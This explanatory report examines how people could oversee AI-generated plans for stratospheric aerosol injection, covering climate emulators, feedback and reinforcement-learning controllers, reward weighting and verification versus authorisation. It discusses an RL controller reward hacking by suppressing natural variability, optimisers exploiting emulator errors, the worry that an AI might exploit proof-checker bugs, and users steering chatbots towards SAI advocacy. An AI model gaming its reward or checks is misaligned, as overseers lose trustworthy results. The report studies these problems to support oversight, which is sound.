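# How to oversee AI-recommended interventions that are planetary-scale and hard to reverse

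## Solar geoengineering and the oversight problem it illustrates

Solar geoengineering, also called solar radiation modification (SRM), is the deliberate reflection of some sunlight back to space to cool the Earth. Nobody has yet done it on a scale that would change the climate, but interest is growing. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik for a three-day summit on deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) described a field still deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

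An AI system may one day recommend an action that would affect the whole planet and that nobody could easily undo, and the people who have to decide may be unable to check its reasoning. Solar geoengineering is a useful case for studying this problem because its supporters and critics have argued for years, mostly without considering AI, about claims that no one can fully test in advance and about who has the right to decide.

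### How it would work

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). Aircraft would carry fine reflective particles, or a gas that turns into them, up to the stratosphere, which starts at about 8 km at high latitudes and about 20 km in the tropics. Most modelling studies assume the gas is sulfur dioxide, which turns into sulfate particles over roughly a month. The particles would slightly increase the share of incoming sunlight that the Earth reflects, which is already about 30% according to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* (2025).

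Climate scientists measure such a change as radiative forcing, the shift in the balance between energy reaching and leaving the Earth, in watts per square metre. The carbon dioxide people have added since pre-industrial times has a warming effect of about 2.3 watts per square metre, and SAI would have a cooling effect.

Particles last one to two years in the stratosphere, long enough for winds to spread them across a hemisphere, but only days or weeks in the lower atmosphere. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the Earth's surface cooled by around 0.3°C at the peak. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, draws on such eruptions and on climate models to judge that SAI could start to lower global temperatures within months. The Royal Society estimates that sustaining 1°C of cooling would take around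 1,800 flights a day, each carrying 15 tonnes, compared with about 650 take-offs a day at London's Heathrow airport.

SAI would mask warming without removing its cause, because SRM does not reduce the amount of greenhouse gas in the atmosphere (UN Scientific Advisory Board, *Solar Radiation Modification*, 2025). Carbon dioxide would keep acidifying the oceans. It also lasts far longer than the particles, with about a fifth of any pulse still in the air after 1,000 years. A cooling programme would therefore need constant renewal for decades or even centuries, and an abrupt stop would cause termination shock, a rapid return of the masked warming.

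The cooled climate would also differ from the old one. Average global rainfall would fall, and by more than if emission cuts had produced the same cooling. Lazard notes that simulations differ even on whether rainfall in some regions would rise or fall. The effects depend heavily on where the particles are injected. In models, injecting them only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, can cause large shifts in tropical rain, while injecting them at about 30° north and south cools the planet more evenly. A plan for SAI must therefore specify the material, amount, place, season and duration, and two plans with the same effect on the global average can affect particular countries very differently.

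### Modelling, experiment and deployment

The word "geoengineering" covers activities with very different stakes. One of them is modelling, which releases nothing into the atmosphere. Researchers run a climate model, a program that applies the laws of physics to a grid of cells typically 100 km wide, and compare simulated worlds with and without SAI. Most of the evidence about SAI comes from this work. *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (Poulin, 2026) describes the main joint effort, the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling groups in several countries have run shared scenarios since 2011. Still, far fewer models have simulated SRM than ordinary climate change.

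An outdoor experiment releases a small amount of material to study one process, such as how particles disperse or react with the air. Talati (2025), in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering*, gives the example of about one kilogram of aerosol, far less than a plane flight emits. The best-known proposal is the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), in which Harvard researchers wanted to release a few kilograms of calcium carbonate from a balloon and measure the changes in air chemistry. Pinatubo released billions of times more material. Opposition from Sami leaders in Sweden helped stop a test of the balloon platform in 2021, and the project ended in 2024.

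An experiment of that size can improve the chemistry in a model, but it cannot show how SAI would affect rainfall. According to the National Academies' *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), rainfall varies so much naturally that producing a detectable change would require altering radiative forcing across a hemisphere or the globe for decades. A trial like that would already be deployment, meaning a sustained release intended to change the climate.

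Some private activity falls between the two. Make Sunsets, an American start-up that sells "cooling credits", has launched balloons of sulfur dioxide since 2022. According to Poulin, the company told the US environmental regulator in 2025 that the balloons had released about 0.1 tons. Pinatubo emitted roughly 150 million times as much. The company aims to cool the planet, but the quantity is far too small to do so. Stardust Solutions, a more ambitious US-Israeli start-up, has raised $75 million since 2023. In May 2026 it disclosed that its method relies on tiny silica particles, as Hiar (2026) reported in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*.

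### Planetary-scale and hard to reverse

An intervention is planetary-scale when its effects reach the whole Earth. With stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), a decision in one country would alter the weather for people elsewhere who had no part in it. A local dam may flood a valley and leave farms downstream short of water, but the people it harms live along one river and usually know which government to complain to.

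An intervention is hard to reverse when stopping it does not restore the earlier state in time to help the people affected, or when stopping does serious harm of its own. A gene drive, a genetic change built to spread through a wild population, is an extreme example, because once the altered animals are released, their breeding can keep spreading the change even if people no longer want it. By contrast, the cooling from SAI fades soon after the flights stop. But if emissions continue during the programme, each further year of SAI adds to the warming that would follow if it stopped.

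### Four roles for AI

AI could be used in a cooling programme to simulate the climate, optimise a plan, write and argue for a proposal, or operate the system once it is running.

Full climate models are slow and need a lot of computing power. Farley, MacMartin and colleagues observe that this limits how many SAI scenarios anyone can explore, from steady cooperation to several parties injecting particles with different aims. An emulator, a fast approximation of a slower model, makes it practical to run many more. Some emulators are now AI systems trained on climate data. One of them, Planet Parasol, lets members of the public try out SAI scenarios. Its makers urge readers to take SAI seriously in the essay that presents it, *To fight climate change, it's time to consider geoengineering*.

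In optimisation, people state a goal and an algorithm searches for the intervention that best meets it. Dubey, Abbot and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Optimizing Geoengineering Interventions Using Differentiable Climate Models*, warmed the oceans of a simulated Earth by 4°C, then used an optimiser to find how strongly to cool five bands of ocean to return land temperatures to normal. The plan it found removed about 92% of the warming on land. The plan depended heavily on how they worded the goal. When they asked only for the right average land temperature, the optimiser concentrated its cooling on the equator and dried out the tropics. Rainfall largely recovered when they asked for the right geographical pattern of temperature instead, even though rainfall was not part of the goal. This study used idealised ocean cooling rather than simulating particles. Quan, Koll and colleagues (2025), in *Solar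 geoengineering strategies based on Reinforcement Learning*, let a trial-and-error learning algorithm control stratospheric aerosol in a global climate model.

AI can be used in writing and arguing about solar geoengineering, from gathering the literature to answering objections. *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* (Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues, 2025) says that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, will have to decide how far to use AI to find studies, assess them and communicate the results. Some advocates of cooling have already tried to change how chatbots discuss stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). In a mailing-list thread, *AI on SAI*, Chris (2025) described questioning the chatbot Perplexity until it said it would give more "balanced" answers about SAI in future. Another member reported moving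 the chatbot Grok from total opposition to qualified acceptance in under three minutes. A later post in the thread explained that one conversation does not change a chatbot's answers to other users. A few anecdotes are also weak evidence of any wider influence, but they do suggest that a fluent AI-written case for SAI may depend heavily on who asked for it.

Operating the system means deciding, month after month, how much to inject and where. Researchers already do this in simulations with feedback controllers, algorithms that compare the temperature with a target and adjust the injections. *Advocating Feedback Control for Human-Earth System Applications* (2024) describes controlling three quantities together: the global average temperature, the difference between the hemispheres, and the difference between the equator and the poles. Such controllers need not involve machine learning, though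 *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) proposed it for fine-tuning where and when to release particles. Meeting a controller's targets would not rule out harm. In one set of simulations from 2017 that Poulin summarises, the injections offset the projected warming, but the models showed extreme adverse effects on temperature and rainfall in some regions. An AI in this role would also be difficult to supervise because it would keep making new decisions long after the original approval.

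As of early December 2026, there is no public record of a government or company acting on a geoengineering plan written by an AI system. Make Sunsets has released material into the atmosphere and Stardust wants to sell a complete system, but there is no public evidence that either company's plan came from an AI. The optimisers and controllers described above have been run only on simulated climates.

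### Why reviewers come to depend on the proposer

That could change fairly quickly. As of late 2026, the strongest general-purpose AI systems can work on their own for long stretches and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One system could plausibly run the simulations, select a plan and write the case for it. The proposer is the AI system that produces a plan or the evidence for it. The overseer is the person or body that reviews the plan, and may be less capable than the proposer.

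Reviewers can usually check technical work by repeating the calculation, following the reasoning, or waiting to see whether it works. None of these is easy with an SAI plan. Repeating the calculation takes climate models and specialists that many governments lack, and a reviewer who borrows the proposer's emulator will reproduce any errors in it. If the plan came out of a search through thousands of candidates, there may be little reasoning to follow beyond the fact that it scored best. Waiting for the result means deploying first, and the Royal Society warns that it might still take decades to confidently detect the effect on surface temperatures. The reviewer ends up relying on the proposer for the forecast, the list of alternatives, and an honest account of what could go wrong.

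An overseer could refuse every plan that it cannot check for itself. This would block bad plans but also good ones, and refusing a good plan can harm people as the planet warms. Researchers in scalable oversight are instead looking for methods that let a weaker overseer supervise a more capable AI system, for example by having a second AI look for flaws in the first one's work. If such methods succeed, they will help people establish what is true, but they will not settle who may act on it.

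### Verification and authorisation

Verification means establishing whether a claim in the plan is true. Authorisation means that someone entitled to allow the action has decided to do so, and either can happen without the other.

A company could correctly calculate how much sulfur dioxide a year would cool the Earth by half a degree and still have no right to change everyone's climate. A milder version of this problem arose in Alameda, California, in 2024, when researchers led by the University of Washington sprayed sea salt from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier to study a technique for brightening clouds. Independent studies found no harm to health or the environment, and the organisers had made sure in advance that they were complying with the law. But local officials and residents did not understand the full scope of the work until after it began, and the city council stopped it.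 Talati attributes the backlash to the lack of transparency and consultation. The researchers had legal permission of a kind, so this is not a pure case of acting without authority, but good evidence of safety did not settle whose consent they needed.

Suppose that an international body with a full legal mandate approves an SAI plan because the proposer's forecast shows the Asian summer monsoon holding steady, and then the rains fail. According to the Royal Society, climate models have long misrepresented this monsoon, which directly affects billions of people. The models, it says, often simulate a circulation that is too weak and does not reach far enough north. In this hypothetical case, the body had the authority to decide but relied on a false forecast, which a larger majority would not have corrected.

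The two questions are easiest to confuse when a technical setting contains a value judgement. A reviewer could confirm that the optimiser of Dubey and colleagues had restored the average land temperature, as instructed, and miss that following that instruction had dried out the tropics. People have to choose whether to aim for the average or the pattern, and those who live near the equator have an obvious interest in the choice. Machen (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, argues for keeping climate AI within expert and public debate, and for giving weight to knowledge that cannot be quantified. The National Academies define a decision maker as anyone "with the authority to determine the course of future actions". By that definition, an AI system that only supplies the forecast is not a decision maker, even if the decision depends heavily on its work, but one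 that people have put in charge of the injections might be.

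## How an algorithm arrives at a plan for cooling the planet

A plan for cooling the planet by stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) sets how much aerosol to inject, where, and in which season, and there are too many possible combinations for people to try by hand. *Expanding the geoengineering design space* (Lee et al., 2020) calls SAI a "design problem" rather than a "yes or no" one. People choose a climate model, decide which quantities an algorithm may adjust, and write a formula that scores the simulated result. The algorithm then searches for the settings with the best score.

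### Feedback controllers

The established tool is the linear feedback controller, which changes the amount injected in proportion to the gap between the temperature and its target. Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues (2017), in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, used one in a detailed climate model that simulated high greenhouse gas emissions. They aimed to keep the global average temperature, and the temperature differences between the hemispheres and between the equator and the poles, at their 2020 levels until 2099. Once per simulated year, the controller reset the amount of sulfur dioxide entering the stratosphere at latitudes 15° and 30° north and south.

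The core of the method is short enough to work through by hand. The researchers first estimated how much aerosol each year's expected warming would call for, and the feedback then corrected that estimate. For the global average temperature, the correction was:

extra aerosol = 0.028 × (latest year's error) + 0.028 × (sum of all yearly errors so far)

The error is measured in °C and the aerosol in optical depth, a measure of how much sunlight the layer blocks. The global average optical depth reached about 0.2 after the Pinatubo eruption. If the latest year was 0.2°C too warm, and all the errors so far, including that one, add up to 0.5, the formula adds 0.0056 for the latest error and 0.014 for the sum. The total is about 0.02, which is a tenth of Pinatubo's peak and enough for roughly 0.1°C of extra cooling. The formula includes the sum to correct a small error that persists from year to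 year.

In the simulation, the three quantities typically stayed within 0.19°C, 0.06°C and 0.04°C of their targets. In the last year, this took 51 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide, more than three times what the eruption of Mount Pinatubo released. One side effect was that the high latitudes ended up too cool in summer and too warm in winter, because the targets were annual averages and the particles cool only when there is sunlight to reflect. Global rainfall also fell below its 2020 level.

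Such a simple formula makes mistakes fairly easy to trace. The initial estimate of how much sulfur dioxide the Southern Hemisphere needed was far too high. Kravitz and colleagues found that it was based on ten-year simulations, which were too short to capture the slow response of the Southern Ocean. The yearly corrections made up for the error. They did not test the controller in a second climate model, a step they consider crucial, because very few models represented the aerosols well enough.

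The main drawback of these controllers is that they handle few goals. Engineers have to measure how each injection site affects each goal and how the goals interfere with one another. According to Quan and colleagues, nobody has yet used such an algorithm to control more than three climate objectives at once. Meeting temperature targets does not restore rainfall either. Dubey and colleagues report that a controller in Lee and colleagues' work restored precipitation only when precipitation was itself a target.

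### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold, 2019) proposed using this method to plan SAI. In December 2025, Quan and colleagues published a working demonstration in a three-dimensional climate model. They abruptly doubled the simulated carbon dioxide, from 390 to 780 parts per million. Without aerosol, the model warmed by 2.67°C over 30 years, on top of the 1°C of warming since pre-industrial times.

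A neural network replaces the controller's formula. Its input is two maps of how far the climate, averaged over the previous five years, has moved from the present day. One map shows surface temperature, and the other shows precipitation minus evaporation, which is roughly the water left over for soils and rivers. Every month, the network updates the aerosol concentration in seven latitude bands, with the same value at every longitude within a band.

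Each month earns a reward r:

r = −√[(H/H₀)² + (W/W₀)²]

H is the heat error. To calculate it, the researchers average the surface temperature around each circle of latitude and over five years, take the absolute difference from the present-day value, and then average across latitudes, weighted by area. W is the water error, calculated in the same way from precipitation minus evaporation. H₀ and W₀ are the errors when carbon dioxide doubles and no aerosol is added. Dividing by them puts degrees and millimetres of water on a common scale. The total reward R is the sum of r over the 360 months of a 30-year run.

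A perfect match to the present-day climate would score zero. A month whose heat and water errors were both as large as in the untreated climate would score −√2, or about −1.41.

At the start of training, the network's outputs are random. It makes 360 monthly decisions in each 30-year episode, and its parameters are updated each month to favour aerosol patterns that led to a better reward. After each episode, the climate model returns to its starting point and the same doubling of carbon dioxide begins again. The total reward for an episode, R, was about −400 at first, or −1.11 per month. After 34 episodes it reached −99, or −0.28 per month, and further training did not improve it.

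For comparison, Quan and colleagues looked for the best plan that used the same aerosol concentration everywhere and at all times. That plan scored −124, and the trained network reduced the penalty by a further 20%, a modest gain over a simple benchmark. They did not run a linear controller on the same task, so it is unknown whether one would do better than the network. The final evaluation also repeated the scenario used in training, so it does not show how the network would perform under a different path of emissions.

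Before using the climate model, the researchers tested the algorithm on 21 versions of a much simpler one, for which they could calculate the best aerosol pattern exactly, and it found the right answer. This is good evidence that the algorithm can maximise a reward, but not that people should want what the reward measures.

### Results on three tasks

In the task described so far, cooling begins as soon as carbon dioxide doubles, and the goal is to prevent further warming. The trained network kept the amount of aerosol almost constant, at about 30 milligrams above each square metre of the Earth's surface.

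In another task, cooling begins about five years later, once the planet is 2.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times, and the goal is to return to the present-day climate. The network began with almost 45 milligrams and reduced this to about 30 within ten years. Quan and colleagues explain the large initial dose with a one-line equation for the planet's heat balance. The climate has already stored heat by the time cooling begins, and extra aerosol removes it faster. They warn that anyone launching a programme in an emergency would therefore have an incentive to begin with a large dose.

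The remaining task also starts late, but its reward counts only temperatures within 30° of the equator. It represents a programme meant to protect tropical regions from dangerous heat. The network again started with a high dose and then reduced it, using less aerosol overall.

For the two global tasks, the rewards came close to what the model's natural variability would produce without climate change, leaving little room for improvement by that measure. The tropical strategy fell well short of that level. When the goal was to prevent further warming, the network kept the pattern of precipitation minus evaporation mostly within its natural range but left the tropics too cool and the poles too warm. The reward measures the size of an error but not its direction, so the best score may involve accepting some warming at the poles.

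### The choice of objective and weights

A reward formula reduces a disagreement about what people want to a single number, and this one contains several value judgements. Its target is the present-day climate, so the algorithm gets no reward for undoing the first degree of warming, even though that warming has already harmed some people. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold suggested using the pre-industrial climate as the target instead.

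Averaging around circles of latitude hides differences between places on the same circle. West Africa and southern India share some latitudes. If one became wetter and the other drier by the same amount over equal areas, the changes would cancel out and the reward would reflect no error. The network's input includes a full map, but the reward does not favour using it to avoid harming one region while another gains. The average is also weighted by area, so a stretch of empty ocean counts as much as a crowded stretch of land of the same size.

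The tropical task goes further and leaves out most of Europe and all changes in rainfall. Quan and colleagues chose these settings to test whether the method works, and do not recommend any of them as policy. A government that adopted the method would have to choose its own settings, and Kravitz and colleagues call choosing the most important objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake".

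Heat and water count equally in the reward, and an invented example shows how much this weighting can matter. Plan A leaves 20% of the untreated heat error and 50% of the untreated water error, while plan B leaves 50% and 30%. The table scores both plans with the formula as it stands and then with the squared water term counted twice, and the plan whose score is closer to zero wins.

| | Heat error left | Water error left | Equal weights | Water counted twice |
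|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 20% | 50% | **−0.54** | −0.73 |
| Plan B | 50% | 30% | −0.58 | **−0.66** |

Plan A scores better when the heat and water terms have equal weight, but plan B scores better once the water term counts more than about 1.3 times as much, even though neither plan's climate has changed. People in a city with deadly heatwaves might reasonably prefer plan A, while those in a dry farming region might prefer plan B. Better climate science could make the percentages more accurate, but it could not show which weight is right. Reviewers may never see this comparison, because an algorithm trained with equal weights would return something like plan A and might never produce plan B.

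Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed a reward based on the worst-affected place. They add up the changes in rainfall and temperature at each place, giving each variable an explicit weight, and use the largest total as the penalty. A plan that is excellent on average but ruins one region therefore scores badly. However, a small improvement for the worst-affected place would also outweigh large improvements everywhere else. They also suggested adjusting for population and for how well each region can adapt, which would require more judgements.

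A reviewer may not be able to tell from the score alone that the objective was badly chosen. In the study by Dubey and colleagues, the plan that dried out the tropics removed 93.2% of the warming on land and the pattern-based plan removed 92.3%, so a reviewer who looked only at those figures would have picked the worse plan. The researchers advise evaluating every plan on variables that its objective leaves out.

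### Natural variability and other limits

Some years are naturally warmer or wetter than others. A reward that penalises every departure from the target would penalise these swings too, even in a climate with no long-term change. An algorithm could then raise its score by using aerosol to smooth out the swings. AI researchers call it reward hacking when an algorithm achieves a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

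To limit this problem, Quan and colleagues used five-year averages in the reward, so that a warm year and a cool year largely cancel out before the penalty applies. They report that this prevented large changes in variability. In the task of preventing further warming, however, the network scored slightly better than the natural climate would have, which means it still suppressed a little of the variability. The researchers could look for this side effect because they had anticipated it.

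The paper also lists several simplifications. Its climate model is old and coarse, with grid cells about 600 km wide at the equator, and its simplified ocean has no currents. The simulated particles do not drift with the wind or clump together. Real particles tend to grow as the layer thickens, so each additional tonne has less effect, but the study accounts for this only by capping the concentration. The network also sets the concentration directly, whereas a real operator could control only how much to inject and where, and would depend on the winds to spread the particles. Reflective, a non-profit group that works on SAI, is developing software that uses machine learning to link models of particle formation with models of atmospheric circulation.

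Nobody can guarantee that a trained network will remain stable. An unstable one could respond to a small change in the climate with growing swings in the aerosol. Trained networks are also difficult to interpret. Reviewers can run a network and look at the aerosol patterns it produces, but they cannot read the reasons for those patterns from its parameters. Researchers can sometimes work out the reasons afterwards, as they did for the heavy starting dose, but that was one broad feature of the strategy. A plan with hundreds of monthly settings would leave much more to explain.

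### Climate emulators

Reinforcement learning requires a lot of simulation. Quan and colleagues estimate that training in a state-of-the-art climate model would take around 3,000 simulated years, or about two months on 2,000 processors, so researchers often use AI emulators instead.

Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold planned to build an emulator of HadCM3, a climate model that needs about 15 hours on a single processor to simulate a year. The emulator would take milliseconds. An algorithm could then choose one of ten aerosol levels for each of 73 latitude bands. There are 10⁷³ possible combinations for every year, but they would train the emulator on just 2,000 samples of the full model's output.

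More recent emulators draw on far more data. For *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation*, Irvin, Han and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 33,000 simulated years from ten climate models, including 39 SAI experiments. A version of their emulator trained on a smaller dataset produces ten years of monthly climate maps in about 11 seconds. They kept the SAI runs of a British climate model, UKESM, out of the training data and tested the full version on them. The typical error was 0.727, about 30% larger than the 0.561 for an ordinary emissions scenario in the same model. The emulator tracked the global average well for most of the century, but less well at the start. It does not enforce conservation of energy or mass, and Irvin and colleagues warn that it may generalise poorly to extreme conditions.

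People already use emulators in public argument. In a letter to readers, *How to Cool a Warming Planet*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that the risks of cooling the planet are much lower than those of runaway climate change, citing his examination of several AI climate models. Ng helped develop both Planet Parasol and the emulator of Irvin and colleagues.

### How an optimiser can exploit an emulator's errors

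An emulator is most reliable in conditions like those it learned from. A cooling programme would combine high carbon dioxide with a thick layer of aerosol, and no historical record contains that combination. The review *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) treats reliability under such unseen conditions as a central question for AI climate models.

*AIMIP Phase 1* (2026) compared how several AI models responded when their oceans were warmed by 2°C and 4°C. Physics-based models predict that land will warm more than the sea. Some of the AI models reproduced this, some warmed land and sea by similar amounts, and three underestimated the warming even over the ocean. The emulator in *LUCIE-3D* (2025) did better on a different test. It correctly warmed the surface and cooled the stratosphere as carbon dioxide rose, but only partly reproduced the stratosphere's natural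 variability.

An optimiser can make such errors worse, because it selects the plan with the best predicted score. If 1,000 plans would each actually remove 80% of the warming, and an emulator's predictions are randomly wrong by up to 10 percentage points in either direction, the top-ranked plan will probably have a predicted score of almost 90%. It is no better than the others and ranks first because the emulator overrated it the most. If the errors are larger for unusual plans, the optimiser will also tend to select them.

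Dubey and colleagues ran the same optimisation in three models, and one produced a different plan from the other two. When they warmed the ocean by 4°C, land warmed by 3.8°C in the physics-based model and by 3.9°C in NeuralGCM, a hybrid of physics and machine learning. In LUCIE, an emulator that learned entirely from data, land warmed by only 1.8°C. The plan optimised in LUCIE put the strongest cooling at 20° north and south and the weakest at 45° north, where the plans from the other two models put the strongest. When tested in LUCIE itself, this plan removed 82% of the warming on land.

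LUCIE also produced a slightly worse pattern of land temperature when the researchers cooled all five ocean bands by 4°C than when they applied no cooling, even though 4°C nearly cancels the warming they had imposed. They suspect that LUCIE handles land poorly in unfamiliar conditions. The experiment does not measure how much of the 82% came from such errors, but it shows that an emulator's faults can move the cooling to different latitudes while the score still looks good.

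Developers can reduce the problem with better training data. Standard emissions scenarios resemble one another, which makes it hard for an emulator to learn the separate effects of greenhouse gases and aerosols. *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation* (Womack, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to design a more varied scenario. In a simple climate model, an emulator trained on that scenario alone outperformed one trained on six standard scenarios. Hybrid models are another option, but one of them, NeuralGCM, became unstable after roughly a year in tests by Dubey and colleagues.

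A more direct safeguard is to run the winning plan in the full climate model, as Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold proposed. Agrawal and Schroder de Witt (2023) describe a project that alternates between updating the emulator and searching for a better strategy. If each update includes full-model runs of the latest plan, it can correct the emulator errors that the search has found.

Full climate models also produce different results. Dubey and colleagues cite earlier work in which the same SAI objectives led to substantially different strategies in two versions of a single model. Most searches for an optimal strategy have used one model, the American CESM. *Comparing stratospheric aerosol injection strategy optimization in CESM and UKESM* (Brody, MacMartin and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to a second. When Dubey and colleagues replayed the plan from their physics-based model in the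 other two, it still beat uniform cooling in both. But it cut the squared error in rainfall only to about half in those models, compared with about a seventh in the original. Replaying a plan can show that a strategy depends on one model's quirks, but it cannot reveal an error that all the models share.

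## Which claims in such a plan can be tested before acting

Reviewers can catch some errors in a cooling plan before deployment, but others will show up only once the plan is under way. Suppose an AI system writes that eight million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, adjusted by its controller, will safely hold warming at 1.5°C and leave the world better off. That sentence could contain both kinds of error, and an overseer has to break it into separate claims because they need different evidence.

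| Kind of claim | Example from an SAI plan | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | The controller's formula brings the temperature error to zero in a given set of equations | A proof |
| Testable in a laboratory | The particles do not damage lungs at the concentrations people would breathe | Toxicity tests |
| Testable in a small outdoor experiment | Sulfur dioxide released from an aircraft forms particles of the intended size | A small release, with instruments sampling the plume |
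| Observable only at full scale | The Asian summer monsoon stays within its usual range | Years of observation during deployment |
| A matter of value | Cooler cities are worth drier farmland elsewhere | No measurement, because people have to choose |

Strong evidence for one of these claims can make the others seem better supported than they are, but even a correct proof about the controller is not evidence for claims about the monsoon.

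### What a proof can settle

A weak reviewer has the best chance against a strong proposer when the claim is mathematical. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the day after its release, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

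Nobody had to read the proof because Lean reduces it to elementary steps and passes them to a kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof, how they found it or whether they are honest. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes and another in about 28. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check.

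Proof checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one try this unless asked. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, one of two checkers that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

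People still have to read the statement being proved. For the Riemann hypothesis, it is only a couple of lines long. Wherever a certain function equals zero, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the real part of its input must be ½. Experts had already vetted this definition of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement.

The meaning of a statement is easy to get wrong. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised one is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of it. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and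 in about 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who heard only that the work came with Lean code might have assumed so.

A theorem about a climate model would be much harder to state, because it would have to define the model, including its equations, grid and rules for clouds and particles. Xena notes that just stating the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes over 10,000 lines of code on top of Lean's standard library. A full climate model would probably take far more, and people would have to check that the code described the model they intended.

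Even then, the proof would be about the model and not about the Earth. Suppose the planet is too warm by an amount e, and each year a controller adds enough aerosol to cancel half of the remaining error, based on an assumed strength of the aerosol. If the real aerosol cools s times as strongly as assumed, then:

next year's error = (1 − s/2) × e

It is easy to prove that the error shrinks towards zero for any s between 0 and 4. *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) reports that climate models' estimates of the cooling from the same amount of sulfur differ about twofold. The proof would be useful because it would hold across that range. But the equation assumes that the aerosol takes full effect within a year and that nothing else changes. The real ocean responds over decades, so the temperature could overshoot and swing back. Only observations of the Earth can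 show how well the equation describes it.

### What laboratory and small outdoor tests can settle

Claims about the physical world differ in how large a test they need. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements that SRM systems should meet* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) into direct harm to people and nature from the particles, changes in atmospheric chemistry, and changes in the climate. It argues that existing data, laboratory work and small field experiments can "substantially constrain" the uncertainty about most of the health and chemistry risks, but cannot determine the effects on the climate.

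The paper comes from Stardust, a start-up that wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Stardust would benefit if governments believed that laboratory tests can establish particle safety, and in the paper it argues for engineered particles over a focus on sulfate alone. The paper's admission about the climate is more credible because it does little to help sales, although Stardust presents a controllable system as the way to manage the climate risk. It also agrees with the National Academies' point that a detectable change in rainfall would require decades of forcing on a vast scale.

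The argument is strongest for toxicity. Researchers expose animals to the particles, find the highest concentration that causes no significant harm, and divide it by the concentration people are likely to breathe. Waxman and colleagues say this ratio should typically be at least 100 to 1,000. A factor of 10 often allows for differences between animals and humans, and another factor of 10 for differences among people. If animals tolerate 1 milligram per cubic metre and people would breathe 1 microgram, the ratio is 1,000. Laboratory tests measure only the concentration animals tolerate. The concentration people would breathe depends on where the particles come down, which researchers estimate from a material budget. The size of the safety margin is also partly a value judgement.

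Claims about chemistry are harder to test. A laboratory can measure how fast a particle reacts with particular gases, but the effect on the ozone layer also depends on temperature, winds and polar clouds, and scientists do not fully understand how some of those clouds form. Waxman and colleagues propose that stratospheric aerosol injection should change the average thickness of the ozone layer across most of the globe by no more than 1 Dobson unit, or about 0.3%. They acknowledge that this limit is slightly below the trend that current measurements can detect over a decade, and too small for current models to resolve in the lower stratosphere. A small test could therefore support the claim that the particles barely react, but it could not directly confirm that the ozone layer would stay within the limit.

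They say the climate is different because predicting its response requires models that cannot calculate every relevant process from basic physics, and because natural swings can hide the effects of SAI for years. They also point out that perfect knowledge of those effects would not identify the best plan, because people would still have to decide which harms matter most. This is the same problem as choosing how to weight heat and water in an algorithm's reward, and a larger experiment would not solve it.

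A pilot programme could also settle how much sunlight the particles reflect. Waxman and colleagues propose starting with a radiative forcing well below 0.3 watts per square metre, which is about the size of the change over the Sun's 11-year cycle. Sampling the particles should determine the forcing to within about 10%. At around 0.3 watts per square metre, instruments should be able to measure the change in the planet's energy balance directly. But a forcing of that size is about an eighth of the warming effect of the carbon dioxide people have added, so such a pilot would itself be a global intervention. It would still leave the monsoon forecast largely untested.

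### How long it would take to detect the cooling

Some simple statistics give a rough idea of how long natural variability could hide the effect of SAI. Suppose SAI cools a place by b degrees per year, and natural variation scatters each year's temperature around that trend with a standard deviation of σ. An analyst fits a straight line to n years of data. The standard error of its slope, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from the true value, is about:

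σ × √(12/n³)

A common rule treats a trend as detected when it is at least twice its standard error. Applying this rule to a trend of size b and rearranging gives:

n³ ≥ 12 × (2σ/b)²

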